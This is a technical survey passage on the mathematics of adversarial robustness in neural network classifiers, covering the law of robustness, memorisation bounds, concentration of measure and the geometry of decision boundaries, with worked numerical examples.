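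If a network has only 245 weights, they must be extremely precise. There are 2^60,000 ways to label 60,000 points with two classes, and each requires a different setting of the weights, so each weight would have to hold about 245 bits. With ordinary 32-bit weights, the network would need at least 1,875 of them.

The number of parameters needed also depends on how far apart the points are. For two classes and points at least δ apart, *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) gives a lower bound of order min{n, log(1/δ) + √n} on the number of parameters. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the logarithm is about 14, so the separation affects this bound only if some points almost coincide.

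### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem applies to n independent examples with labels between −1 and 1. It makes three assumptions.

- **Noise:** if g(x) is the average label at input x, the noise variance σ² = E[(y − g(x))²] is positive. The network fits below the noise level, so its mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε. For an exact fit, ε = σ².
- **Input distribution:** the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on them. The chance that f(x) differs from its mean by at least s is at most 2·exp(−ds²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Uniform inputs on a sphere of radius 1 have this property, as do Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1.
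- **Weight size:** the network has p parameters whose size is at most polynomial in n and d, and small changes to them change the function only slightly.

With high probability, every network in the class that fits this well then satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ ε·√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. If ε is a constant, keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as n and d grow requires p to be of order nd. In a two-layer network, where each hidden unit has about d weights, this means about one unit per example instead of the n/d units that are enough for fitting alone.

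Not all data satisfy isoperimetry. If the inputs are uniform on a line segment in a space with 784 coordinates, position along the segment has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but varies widely. The other 783 coordinates then add nothing to the bound.

### Why smooth functions rarely fit noise

An example with pure noise as labels illustrates the proof. Suppose the labels are random signs and the inputs are Gaussian with typical length 1, so that c = 1.

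1. Take one function f with Lipschitz constant L. The chance that it lies at least 1 above its mean at a random input is at most exp(−d/(2L²)), and the same is true for lying at least 1 below.
2. If the mean of f is zero or less, f must rise at least 1 above it at every example with label 1. If the mean is positive, f must fall more than 1 below it at every example with label −1. Either way, this must happen at about n/2 independent inputs, so the chance that f fits all the labels is at most about exp(−nd/(4L²)).
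3. Suppose the model can represent K different functions. The chance that any of them is this smooth and fits all the labels is at most K·exp(−nd/(4L²)), which is tiny unless log K is at least about nd/(4L²).
4. If p parameters take b bits each, K is at most 2^(bp). The Lipschitz constant of a fit must therefore be at least about √(nd/(2.8bp)).

Real-valued parameters give infinitely many functions, but networks with nearly equal parameters compute nearly the same function. Bubeck and Sellke can therefore count points on a fine grid of parameter values instead of counting functions. The number of grid points depends on how large the parameters can be, so the theorem limits their size and includes a logarithmic factor.

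The constants matter considerably. With n = 60,000, d = 784 and 32-bit weights, the bound in step 4 is about 7.3 for 10,000 parameters and 1.4 for 265,000. Typical pairs of these inputs are about 1.4 apart, so a score that goes from −1 to 1 between them already needs a Lipschitz constant of about 1.4. Beyond 265,000 parameters, this simple count gives no stronger bound than that, although nd is 47 million.

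When the labels are only partly noise, the argument compares f with the average label g. Write zᵢ = yᵢ − g(xᵢ) for the noise in example i. Expanding the squares gives

mean (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² = mean zᵢ² + mean (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² − 2·mean zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)).

The first term on the right is close to σ², and the second cannot be negative. For the training error to fall to σ² − ε, the average of zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) must therefore be at least about ε/2. This means f must correlate with the noise in the training labels, which smooth functions rarely do.

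### MNIST and effective dimension

For MNIST, nd is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million. The pixels do not behave like 784 independent coordinates, because many near the edge are almost always black and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Bubeck and Sellke therefore discuss estimating the required network size for real images with an effective dimension smaller than the number of pixels. If the effective dimension were 20, the product would fall to 1.2 million.

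The amount of noise matters just as much. Suppose we divide the digits into two classes and flip a share η of the labels at random. The noise variance is 4η(1 − η), and ε equals this variance for an exact fit. The table shows the network size at which the theorem's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant drops to 1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Labels flipped | ε | Parameters, dimension 784 | Parameters, dimension 20 |
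|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 47 million | 1.2 million |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.1 million | 156,000 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 74,000 | 1,900 |

These numbers fall so quickly partly because of how the theorem depends on ε. The counting argument gives a stronger result in a simple case. If the true label is 1 everywhere and 1% of labels are flipped, an exact fit must move far from its mean at at least 600 inputs, so the required number of parameters is of order 0.01·nd, or 470,000.

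The theorem gives no bound when the labels have no noise. For example, if the label is a linear function w·x, a linear model with d weights fits any number of examples, and its Lipschitz constant is only the length of w. Standard image datasets have few wrong labels, so 47 million is a poor estimate of the size at which an MNIST network could become smooth.

### Other distributions, losses and weights

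Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the isoperimetry assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). They proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant for any distribution on a bounded region, again for weights of polynomial size. This bound is smaller than Bubeck and Sellke's by a factor of √d, which is 28 for MNIST. Wu and colleagues conclude that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit on some distributions, though a weaker lower bound does not prove this.

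They also proved a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on how steeply the score must change, which holds for any function with any number of parameters. In a bounded region with d dimensions, some pairs among n points must lie within about n^(−1/d) of each other. If noise gives two such points different labels, the score has to change steeply between them. For 60,000 points, n^(1/d) is about 245 in two dimensions but only 1.01 in 784, so the bound has no practical effect on images unless their effective dimension is very low.

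The original theorem uses squared error, but most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared error and common classification losses. The proof uses a decomposition similar to the one above, which also works when the network has several outputs.

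Von Berg and colleagues state a similar law for classifiers, using the ratio of the average output margin to the Lipschitz constant. Under similar assumptions, they find that a classifier needs on the order of nd parameters to have both a low training error and a high ratio.

The limit on weight size is necessary in deeper networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) notes that Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. For two-layer networks with m hidden units, the paper proves the bound of order √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor, without any limit on the weights. The proof covers every continuous piecewise linear activation, including ReLU.

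### Fitting whole balls

Theorems on robust memorisation concern how many parameters are enough for every dataset of a given size, and how many the hardest datasets need. They do not involve noise or an input distribution.

Yu and colleagues measure changes in the L-infinity norm. Let λ be the smallest distance between two training inputs with different labels. No classifier can be right throughout balls of radius r around all the inputs if r is λ/2 or more. For any smaller r and labels 1, 2, 3 and so on, they build a network from one function per example:

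Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ·(1 − eᵢ(x)/(λ − 2r)),

where eᵢ(x) adds up how far each coordinate of x extends beyond the range allowed around xᵢ. The network returns the largest Eᵢ(x), or 0 if they are all negative. Inside the ball around xᵢ, eᵢ is zero and Eᵢ equals the correct label. Any point in a ball with a different label has a coordinate at least λ − r away from that of xᵢ, so eᵢ is at least λ − 2r and Eᵢ is zero or less. The wrong label can therefore never win.

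This takes (n − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 non-zero parameters. For a dataset the size of MNIST, that is about 565 million parameters in a network 120,001 layers deep. As r approaches λ/2, the weights grow without limit because the output must change over a narrower and narrower gap.

For two classes, they also construct a fit with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, 2/λ. It multiplies the label of the nearest training input by max(1 − 2D/λ, 0), where D is the distance to that input. The weights stay moderate, but the number of parameters is of order nd·log d instead of nd. Yu and colleagues also prove that smoothness can be strictly harder to achieve than robustness. For some datasets, two-layer networks of a certain width can classify every point correctly within any given radius below λ/2 of the training inputs, but none has a Lipschitz constant small enough to guarantee every such radius.

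A small network that fits the balls can also be hard to find. Deciding whether a two-layer network with two hidden units can robustly memorise a given dataset is NP-hard. The large network above avoids this difficulty because a formula gives its weights directly.

### How the cost grows with the radius

Fitting a label throughout a very small ball around an input should take few more weights than fitting it at the input alone. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) makes this precise for the L2 norm. Here t is the ball's radius as a fraction of the largest possible radius, which is half the distance between the closest inputs with different labels. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the d weights that any network needs to read its input.

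| Value of t | Parameters enough for every dataset | Parameters needed for some dataset |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | √n |
| 1/(5n√d) to 1/(5√d) | n·d^(1/4)·√t, with small errors | √n |
| 1/(5√d) to 1 | n·d²·t⁴ | t²·d·min(n, d) + √n·min(1/√(1 − t²), √d) |

For n = 60,000 and d = 784, the first range ends at about 0.00000012 and the second at about 0.007. Therefore, only robustness within tiny balls requires no extra parameters.

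Unlike Yu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues count weights that are zero. By their count, the 120,001-layer network has about 660 billion parameters.

The lower bound for large balls comes from the width of the first hidden layer. In one example, the origin has one label, and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 have the other. One hidden unit that adds up the coordinates can separate the two labels, but at d = 784 its decision boundary is only 0.018 from each input, while the best possible distance is 0.5.

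More units are needed to do better. If the first layer has m units, there is a subspace of at least d − m dimensions along which a point can move without changing the input to any of those units. The squared distances from the d unit points to this subspace add up to at most m, so at least one point is within √(m/d) of it. Moving this point and the origin towards each other, each by half that distance, can give them the same first-layer output. The network then gives both the same label, so it can be right throughout the balls only if m is at least t²d. For t = 1/2 and d = 784, the first layer needs at least 196 units, with about 154,000 weights and biases.

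The upper bounds also depend on how far the inputs can be compressed.

1. Project the inputs onto m perpendicular directions chosen at random. With a suitable choice, the distances between inputs shrink by a factor no worse than about √(m/d), while the balls keep their radius.
2. Divide the smaller space into numbered grid cells so that each ball lies inside one cell and no cell contains balls with different labels.
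3. Use the 2021 construction with about √n parameters to turn the cell numbers into labels.

For small t, m can be as low as log n. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) independently showed in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* that a width logarithmic in n is necessary and sufficient for a radius that does not shrink as n grows. For larger t, m must grow in proportion to t²d to keep the balls apart.

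The guarantee in the middle row of the table allows wrong labels on a small part of a ball. Some balls cross the borders between cells, where a continuous network cannot switch cell numbers instantly, so it can mislabel thin slices of them. Kim and colleagues can make the mislabeled share of each ball as small as they like, but an attacker might still find these slices. Adding threshold units, which can switch instantly, removes the errors without changing the order of the parameter count.

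The upper and lower bounds are still far apart for large balls. Doubling t multiplies the upper bound by 16 but the main term of the lower bound by only 4. In the published conference version, Kim and colleagues report that their bounds match for every t, up to logarithmic factors, when the input dimension d is comparable to the number of examples n or larger. This result does not cover MNIST, which has about 77 times as many examples as pixels.

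### Large fragile networks and steep robust ones

Meeting these lower bounds is necessary for a smooth fit but does not guarantee one. A larger network can reproduce any smaller one by setting its extra output weights to zero, so it can reproduce every fragile fit. In the 2022 experiments of Vardi and colleagues, much wider networks were about as fragile as narrow ones. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* cites experiments in which larger networks were more robust, but this does not follow from the size bounds alone.

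A steep network can still be robust. Peng and Yang describe the Lipschitz constant as a proxy for robustness in this literature, but it is an imperfect one. Yu and colleagues' network becomes arbitrarily steep as r approaches λ/2, but its steep parts lie outside the balls, and it is almost as robust at the training inputs as any classifier can be. Showing that a steep network is fragile requires finding steep places close to the data where the label also changes.

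A smooth fit of noisy labels can be robust on the training set without being accurate on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study how this robustness relates to accuracy on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. If an exact fit has Lipschitz constant L, input changes of size up to r raise its mean squared training error to at most L²r². Its error on new examples is at least σ², the variance of the label noise, even without input changes. With 10% of ±1 labels flipped, L = 2 and r = 0.1, the training error under such changes is at most 0.04, but the test error is at least 0.36. No predictor can avoid this test error, because the new labels are noisy too. The gap therefore shows only that the training error is a misleading estimate of the test error.

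Robustness on new inputs may require a much larger network than robustness on finitely many training points. Yu and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Li, Jin and others that robustly fitting two separate infinite sets can take exponentially many parameters.

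## High dimension and the shape of the decision boundary

A classifier can keep the same prediction under strong random noise but change it after a much smaller, deliberately chosen change to the input. This combination is normal in high dimension. Some theorems derive fragility from the dimension and the error rate alone, but only under assumptions about how the data are distributed. Other explanations concern the decision boundary's distance from the data, its orientation and its curvature.

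### Random changes and chosen changes

Take a linear score f(x) = w·x + b with d = 10,000 coordinates and ‖w‖₂ = 1. A change of length r along w moves the score by r. A change of the same length in a random direction moves it by r times that direction's component along w. The squares of a unit vector's 10,000 components add up to 1, so they average 1/10,000, and a typical component is about 1/100 in size. The change along w therefore moves the score about 100 times as far as the random change, or about √d times as far in d dimensions.

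If the boundary is at distance 1, a chosen change slightly longer than 1 always crosses it. Random changes have to be far longer.

| Length of random change | Chance of crossing the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10⁻²³ |
| 20 | 0.00003% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 16% |

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that if a flat decision boundary lies at distance ε from an input with d coordinates, a random change from the ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, and δ = 5ε, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

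They also tested trained networks. For three datasets they trained a separate small network for each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used existing networks. For every image on which an attack could fool the network, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to 5 or 10 times the length of the successful attack. The last two columns give the share of these images on which at least one random change caused an error. The figures for the first three datasets are medians over pairs of classes.

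| Test images | Accuracy | Open to attack | Fooled by noise, 5 times | Fooled by noise, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | no figure | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | no figure | 1.4% |

Random testing misses most of the fragility, but it finds more than the flat-boundary formula predicts. For random changes 10 times as long as the attack, the formula predicts at most a 0.02% chance that at least one of 2,000 will fool the network on a CIFAR-10 image. Part of the gap may arise because the attack searched along one direction per image, so it could overestimate the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were one third shorter, the formula would predict a chance of about 20%.

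Adding random noise during training did not help much either. On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that it barely reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack, even when the noise was large enough to lower accuracy sharply.

Random input changes easily cause errors when the data lie on the decision boundary, as in the two-cube construction of 2023. Sutton and colleagues show the same for data whose typical distance to the boundary shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. Random tests miss the fragility when the distance to the boundary is small but positive.

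### Concentration of measure and the two spheres

In high dimension, almost all of a sphere lies close to any plane through its centre, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/d. In 500 dimensions, 99% of the sphere is therefore within about 0.115 of the plane x₁ = 0.

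It limits how well a classifier can keep its errors away from correctly classified points. Suppose the classifier is wrong on a share μ of the sphere. An isoperimetric inequality, which compares sets of equal size, shows that the errors are farthest from everything else on average when they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the sphere extends down to x₁ = 0.104, almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. For any classifier with error rate μ, the average distance to the nearest error is thus at most about

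Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% allows an average distance of about 1.2 in three dimensions (by direct calculation) but only 0.10 in 500. To double the distance in 500 dimensions, the error rate must fall from 1% to about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to predict which sphere a point was on, using 50 million different points, all correctly labelled. The network made no errors on 20 million new points.

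They then ran projected gradient descent, but rescaled the altered point to its original length after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Neither wrong labels nor a lack of data can explain these errors, which occur on inputs within the data distribution.

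The bound only partly explains the figure of 0.18. The network made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. A classifier that accurate could have an average distance of at least 0.22, so this network's errors lie closer to typical points than the bound requires.

The results of these experiments depended on the dimension. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors in the fully trained network, though a failed attack does not prove that none exist. At 100 dimensions, the average distance settled at about 0.7.

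A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. Its hidden units square their inputs, and after a rotation of the coordinates its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + … + α_dz_d² = 1.

The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly only if every coefficient αᵢ is between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. But a random point spreads its length evenly over the coordinates, so the sum depends almost entirely on the average coefficient. If half of the 500 coefficients are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, all of them are outside this range, but their average is 0.8, and the network misclassifies a random inner point with probability only about 5 × 10⁻³⁴. An opponent can still cause an error by shifting an inner point's length towards the coordinates with coefficient 1.1. Moving the point 0.36 along the sphere is typically enough, which is less than the average distance of about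 0.54 that the bound allows for this error rate.

Trained on unlimited data, the quadratic network found a perfect solution. Trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet 325 of its 500 coefficients were out of range. Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. (A chart in the same paper gives 394 coefficients and 10⁻¹¹, perhaps for another run.)

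They also started the network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell but the loss on the worst inputs rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. The average loss gives almost no weight to errors this rare.

They also trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five training set sizes. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical limit, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. On this dataset, the remaining test error accounts for the networks' fragility to small changes.

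### Bounds for smoothly generated data

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the sphere with a model closer to images. A generator g turns k hidden numbers, each with a standard normal distribution, into an image. It is smooth, in that changing the hidden numbers by a vector of length t changes the image by at most Lt. If no class has more than half of the probability, then for any classifier, the share of images whose label can change under a change of size η is at least

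1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled to a typical length of √k and L = 1, a change of 2L is about 20% of that length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. If L is 5 and k is 100, the change is as long as a typical image, and the bound is useless. The theorem is therefore useful only when there are many hidden numbers and the generator is smooth relative to √k.

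The proof maps the classifier's regions back to the space of hidden numbers and applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Two equally likely classes are hardest to attack when a flat surface separates them in that space, because any other boundary leaves at least as many points close to it. Even with a flat surface, 95% of points lie within a distance of 2 of it.

More classes create more boundaries, which raises the share of images guaranteed to be vulnerable. For changes of size 0.5L, that share is 38% with two equally likely classes, 63% with ten and 83% with 1,000.

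The theorem also explains why a change made for one classifier can fool another. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, and neither assigns more than 45% of images to any one class, the guarantee for η = 2L falls only from 83% to 73% when the same change has to alter both answers.

Changes that take an image outside the set a generator can produce need not be much more dangerous than changes that keep it inside. Fawzi and colleagues modify any given classifier so that it first replaces its input with the nearest image the generator can produce. The modified classifier's robust radius is at least half the size of the smallest change within the generated set that alters the original classifier's answer.

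These guarantees cover any change in the classifier's answer, including correct changes. The theorem also applies to a perfect classifier, whose answer changes only when the altered image belongs to another class. In that case, the theorem shows that the classes themselves are close together.

A model by Sutton and colleagues has the same property. Inputs from two classes are uniformly distributed on balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In 10,000 dimensions it misclassifies at most about 2 inputs in a million, although the balls overlap heavily. A change of length 0.1 can flip the label of at least 99.9998% of inputs, while a random change of that length causes an error at most about 3 times in 100,000. The model therefore explains why random tests fail to detect a nearby boundary. However, a shift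 of 0.1 along the line between the centres maps one ball exactly onto the other. It turns typical inputs of one class into typical inputs of the other, so the classifier is not wrong about the shifted inputs.

### Real images and human vision

Real images do not fill a sphere evenly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a small set of errors on MNIST that is far from most digits. As the errors, they chose the images beyond a plane at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. This set contains 1% of the data, and the average distance to it is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

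A bound that depends only on the error rate therefore cannot explain why the MNIST network is so fragile, because any such bound would have to allow an average distance of 6.59 at a 1% error rate. Gilmer and colleagues also note that adversarial training has increased robustness without reducing test error, which would be impossible if networks were already at the limit.

People mislabel some natural images, but changes too faint for them to see do not alter their answers. Human vision is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every imperfect classifier of natural images must be fragile. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, then no smooth generator with many hidden numbers can describe natural images. Their theorem would still be valid, but its assumption that images come from such a generator would be false for photographs.

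### Feature compression and the square-root gap

Gao and colleagues (2024) offer a different account in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers*. They argue that a network bases each decision on a few combinations of the input coordinates and discards the rest, so an attacker only has to change those combinations. They show that the smallest change that fools the network can be as little as 1/√d the size of the smallest change that fools an optimal classifier, where d is the number of input coordinates.

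An exact linear fit shows where the factor of order √d comes from. Take 10,000 inputs with 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, and fit a score w·x that is 1 at the first input and 0 at all the others. The vector w must be perpendicular to the other 9,999 inputs, so it can point along only one line. The first input's component along that line is a standard normal number, with a median size of 0.67. Moving the input along the line by half of this, 0.34, lowers the score to 1/2, the midpoint between the labels. The inputs are about 141 apart, so changing a nearest-neighbour classifier's label would take a move of about 71, which is about 210 times as far.

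The gap depends heavily on the number of examples. With 5,000 inputs instead of 10,000, w can use about 5,001 directions, and the smallest-norm exact fit tolerates a change of about 35 at the first input, only a factor of two less than nearest neighbour. Every classifier compresses its input to a label, so compression does harm only when it uses a combination in which the classes are barely apart.

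### Distance, direction and curvature

The boundary's distance from the input, its normal, and its curvature determine which changes cross it. The normal is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and the shortest change that crosses the boundary is in this direction. Curvature measures how quickly the normal turns along the boundary. A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R in every direction, and a plane has curvature 0.

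In the plane, suppose an input is at distance 1 from the boundary and can be changed in directions at 60° and 90° to the normal. The boundary can be a straight line, or a circle of radius 2 that either surrounds the input or bends away from it.

| Boundary | Distance at 60° | Distance at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | never reaches it |
| Bends around the input | 1.30 | 1.73 |
| Bends away from the input | never reaches it | never reaches it |

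All three classifiers have the same robust radius, but the curvature of the decision boundary determines in how many other directions a small change can also cross it. By the usual sign convention, a boundary that bends around the input has positive curvature.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attribute fragility to the direction of the boundary. Data often vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A boundary can tilt until it is almost parallel to the data, with hardly any effect on accuracy. Petersen and Zech's classifier for data on a line is an extreme case, because the data do not vary at all in the second coordinate.

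In a less extreme example, two classes are centred at s = −1 and s = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in s around each centre. A second coordinate, t, has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The true label depends on s.

| Tilt of the boundary | Test error | Distance from a class centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.00003% | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.00003% | 0.50 |
| 84° | 0.0004% | 0.10 |

At 84°, changing t by slightly more than 0.1 makes the classifier mislabel a point at a class centre. Natural variation almost never produces such a change, because it is ten standard deviations.

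A decision boundary can tilt this way on MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues placed a plane across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. It cut off only 0.01% of the data, even though its average distance from the data was just 0.084. They constructed the plane by hand, so the result shows that an accurate classifier could be this fragile, but it doesn't show that training produces one.

Tanay and Griffin link tilting to overfitting and find that stronger regularisation reduces tilting in linear classifiers. Another possible cause of tilting is the starting weights that training does not correct, as in the theorem by Melamed and colleagues. But tilting into unused directions cannot explain the errors on the concentric spheres, because the altered points there stayed on the same sphere as the original data.

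### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) assumes that natural images lie near a manifold, a curved surface of much lower dimension than the input space. In this model, training first brings the decision boundary close to the manifold almost everywhere, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image ends up just on the correct side. Every image is therefore close to the boundary, and the smallest change that causes a misclassification is almost perpendicular to the manifold. The altered image looks the same to a person because the change has little to do with how natural images differ from one another.

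In support, they report that harmful changes restricted to an estimated image manifold must be much longer than unrestricted ones. Dimension alone could produce this result. If the score is nearly linear, restricting changes to a random 100-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space leaves only about √(100/3,072) of the gradient's length, so the shortest harmful change becomes about 5.5 times as long. The evidence is convincing only if restricting changes to the image manifold lengthens the shortest harmful change clearly more than restricting them to random subspaces of the same dimension.

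The concentric spheres are also a difficulty for the dimpled account, because their manifold is known exactly and small changes within it can still cause errors. This does not refute the account for photographs, but it shows that a classifier can be fragile even to changes that stay on the manifold.

### Why one change works on many images

A universal perturbation works only if the same direction takes many inputs across the boundary. In Sutton and colleagues' two-ball model, all inputs share one flat boundary and lie at nearly the same distance from it. They prove that in 10,000 dimensions, a change that pushes one input at least 0.05 past the boundary has at least a 91% chance of also changing the answer on another random input of the same class. In lower dimensions the inputs' distances vary more, so the change must push the first input further past the boundary to have the same effect.

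A network's boundary has different normals near different images. Suppose these normals all lie in one 100-dimensional subspace. A random vector in that subspace has a typical component along any given normal of 1/10 of its length, compared with about 1/390 for a random vector in the whole 150,000-dimensional space.

The CaffeNet experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allows a rough check. Their estimates for ImageNet imply a typical distance to the boundary of about 52. A random vector of length 2,000 from the shared subspace should have a component of about 200 along a typical normal to the boundary, and cross the boundary about 40% of the time. They measured nearly 38%. The same calculation for random vectors in the whole space gives almost 0%, but they measured 10%, so the close agreement in the subspace is partly luck. Some images must be much closer to the boundary than the typical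 one, or the boundary must curve.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) develop the second possibility in *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*. If the boundary bends along the same directions around many different images, a change in one of those directions can reach the boundary even when the change is perpendicular to the normal, as in the 90° case above. The same change can then change the predicted label of images whose normals differ.

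### Measured distances and curvature

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary around individual images in many directions. They used a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet-70-16 for CIFAR-10, each with and without adversarial training, and 100 test images that the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's classification, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. All changes had to keep the pixel values valid.

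The search found 50 directions for each image. The table shows the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks when an opponent may use only the first or only the tenth direction.

| L2 length | Standard, 1st | Standard, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
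| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

In the standard network, a change of 0.5 in any of the first ten directions is enough to cross the decision boundary. The distance to the boundary grows smoothly with each new direction, but by less each time. Paiton and colleagues conclude that harmful changes fill large continuous regions. This contradicts the 2013 conjecture that the errors are isolated, and a later proposal that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them.

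Flat boundaries alone could not produce 50 such directions. Once the search has used the normal of a flat boundary, any change perpendicular to that normal runs parallel to the boundary and cannot cross it. With ten classes, at most nine flat boundaries surround an image's region, so an exact search would find at most nine directions. The boundary must therefore curve or have further pieces nearby, although some of the 50 directions may exist only because the search is approximate.

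They also drew 100 random directions within each subspace and usually found the boundary at similar distances. However, they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values. In some subspaces of the standard network, only about 40% of the directions had such a point.

The result was weaker on MNIST. For more than 95% of the test images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. A perturbation of length 2 along the first direction reduced the standard network's accuracy to 2%, but one of the same length along the fourth left it at 72%.

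To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues trained networks with a smooth activation function, because a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces. They used 50 images and ten directions for each. Every boundary point they examined had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and more curved in the subspaces found by the search than in random ones. In the standard network, the average curvature near images tended to be negative, so on average the boundary bent away from them. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it further from the images. A smaller test with ten images on the WideResNet gave similar results.

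Paiton and colleagues also dispute the curvature formulas in earlier work, including those used to explain universal perturbations in terms of curvature. They tested each formula on spheres of radius R, where every curvature should be 1/R. One formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, was often wrong by orders of magnitude. For another, by Poole and colleagues (2016), they report smaller errors, all equal to 1/(dR). An extra curvature of zero for the direction perpendicular to the sphere would produce exactly this error, so the other curvatures from that formula appear to be right. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed correct values for their own cases.

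### Curvature as a cause

The study finds that fragile networks have more strongly curved boundaries, but it compares only two kinds of training, with one trained copy of each CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial training changed the boundary's curvature, its distance from the images, and which wrong classes lie near an image. So flattening the boundary could make a network robust, or it could be a side effect of whatever moves the boundary away.

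Changing the curvature directly is a better test. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2019), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a curvature penalty to the training loss, which made the networks more robust. This is evidence that reducing curvature can help, but the penalty applies to the curvature of the loss rather than of the decision boundary, and it can also change how far the boundary is from an input and in which direction.

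Curvature is neither necessary nor sufficient for fragility. The tilted boundary above is flat, yet a change of 0.1 crosses it. For the concentric spheres, the most robust boundary is a sphere of radius 1.15, which is curved in every direction.

### Boundary volume

The total size of the boundary is another measure of its shape. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate it from the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. By a formula Hermann Weyl proved in 1939, the points within a small distance ε of a smooth surface fill a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area. For a circle of radius 1 and ε = 0.01, the layer has area 0.04π, which is 0.02 times the circumference.

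They draw 100,000 random points from a chosen region and count those whose label changes when the gradient sign method takes a step of ε. The method can miss a label change that exists within that distance, so the count is a lower estimate of how many points lie within ε of the decision boundary. One region consists of small cubes around training images, and another consists of cubes around the points where a line between two differently labelled training images crosses the boundary.

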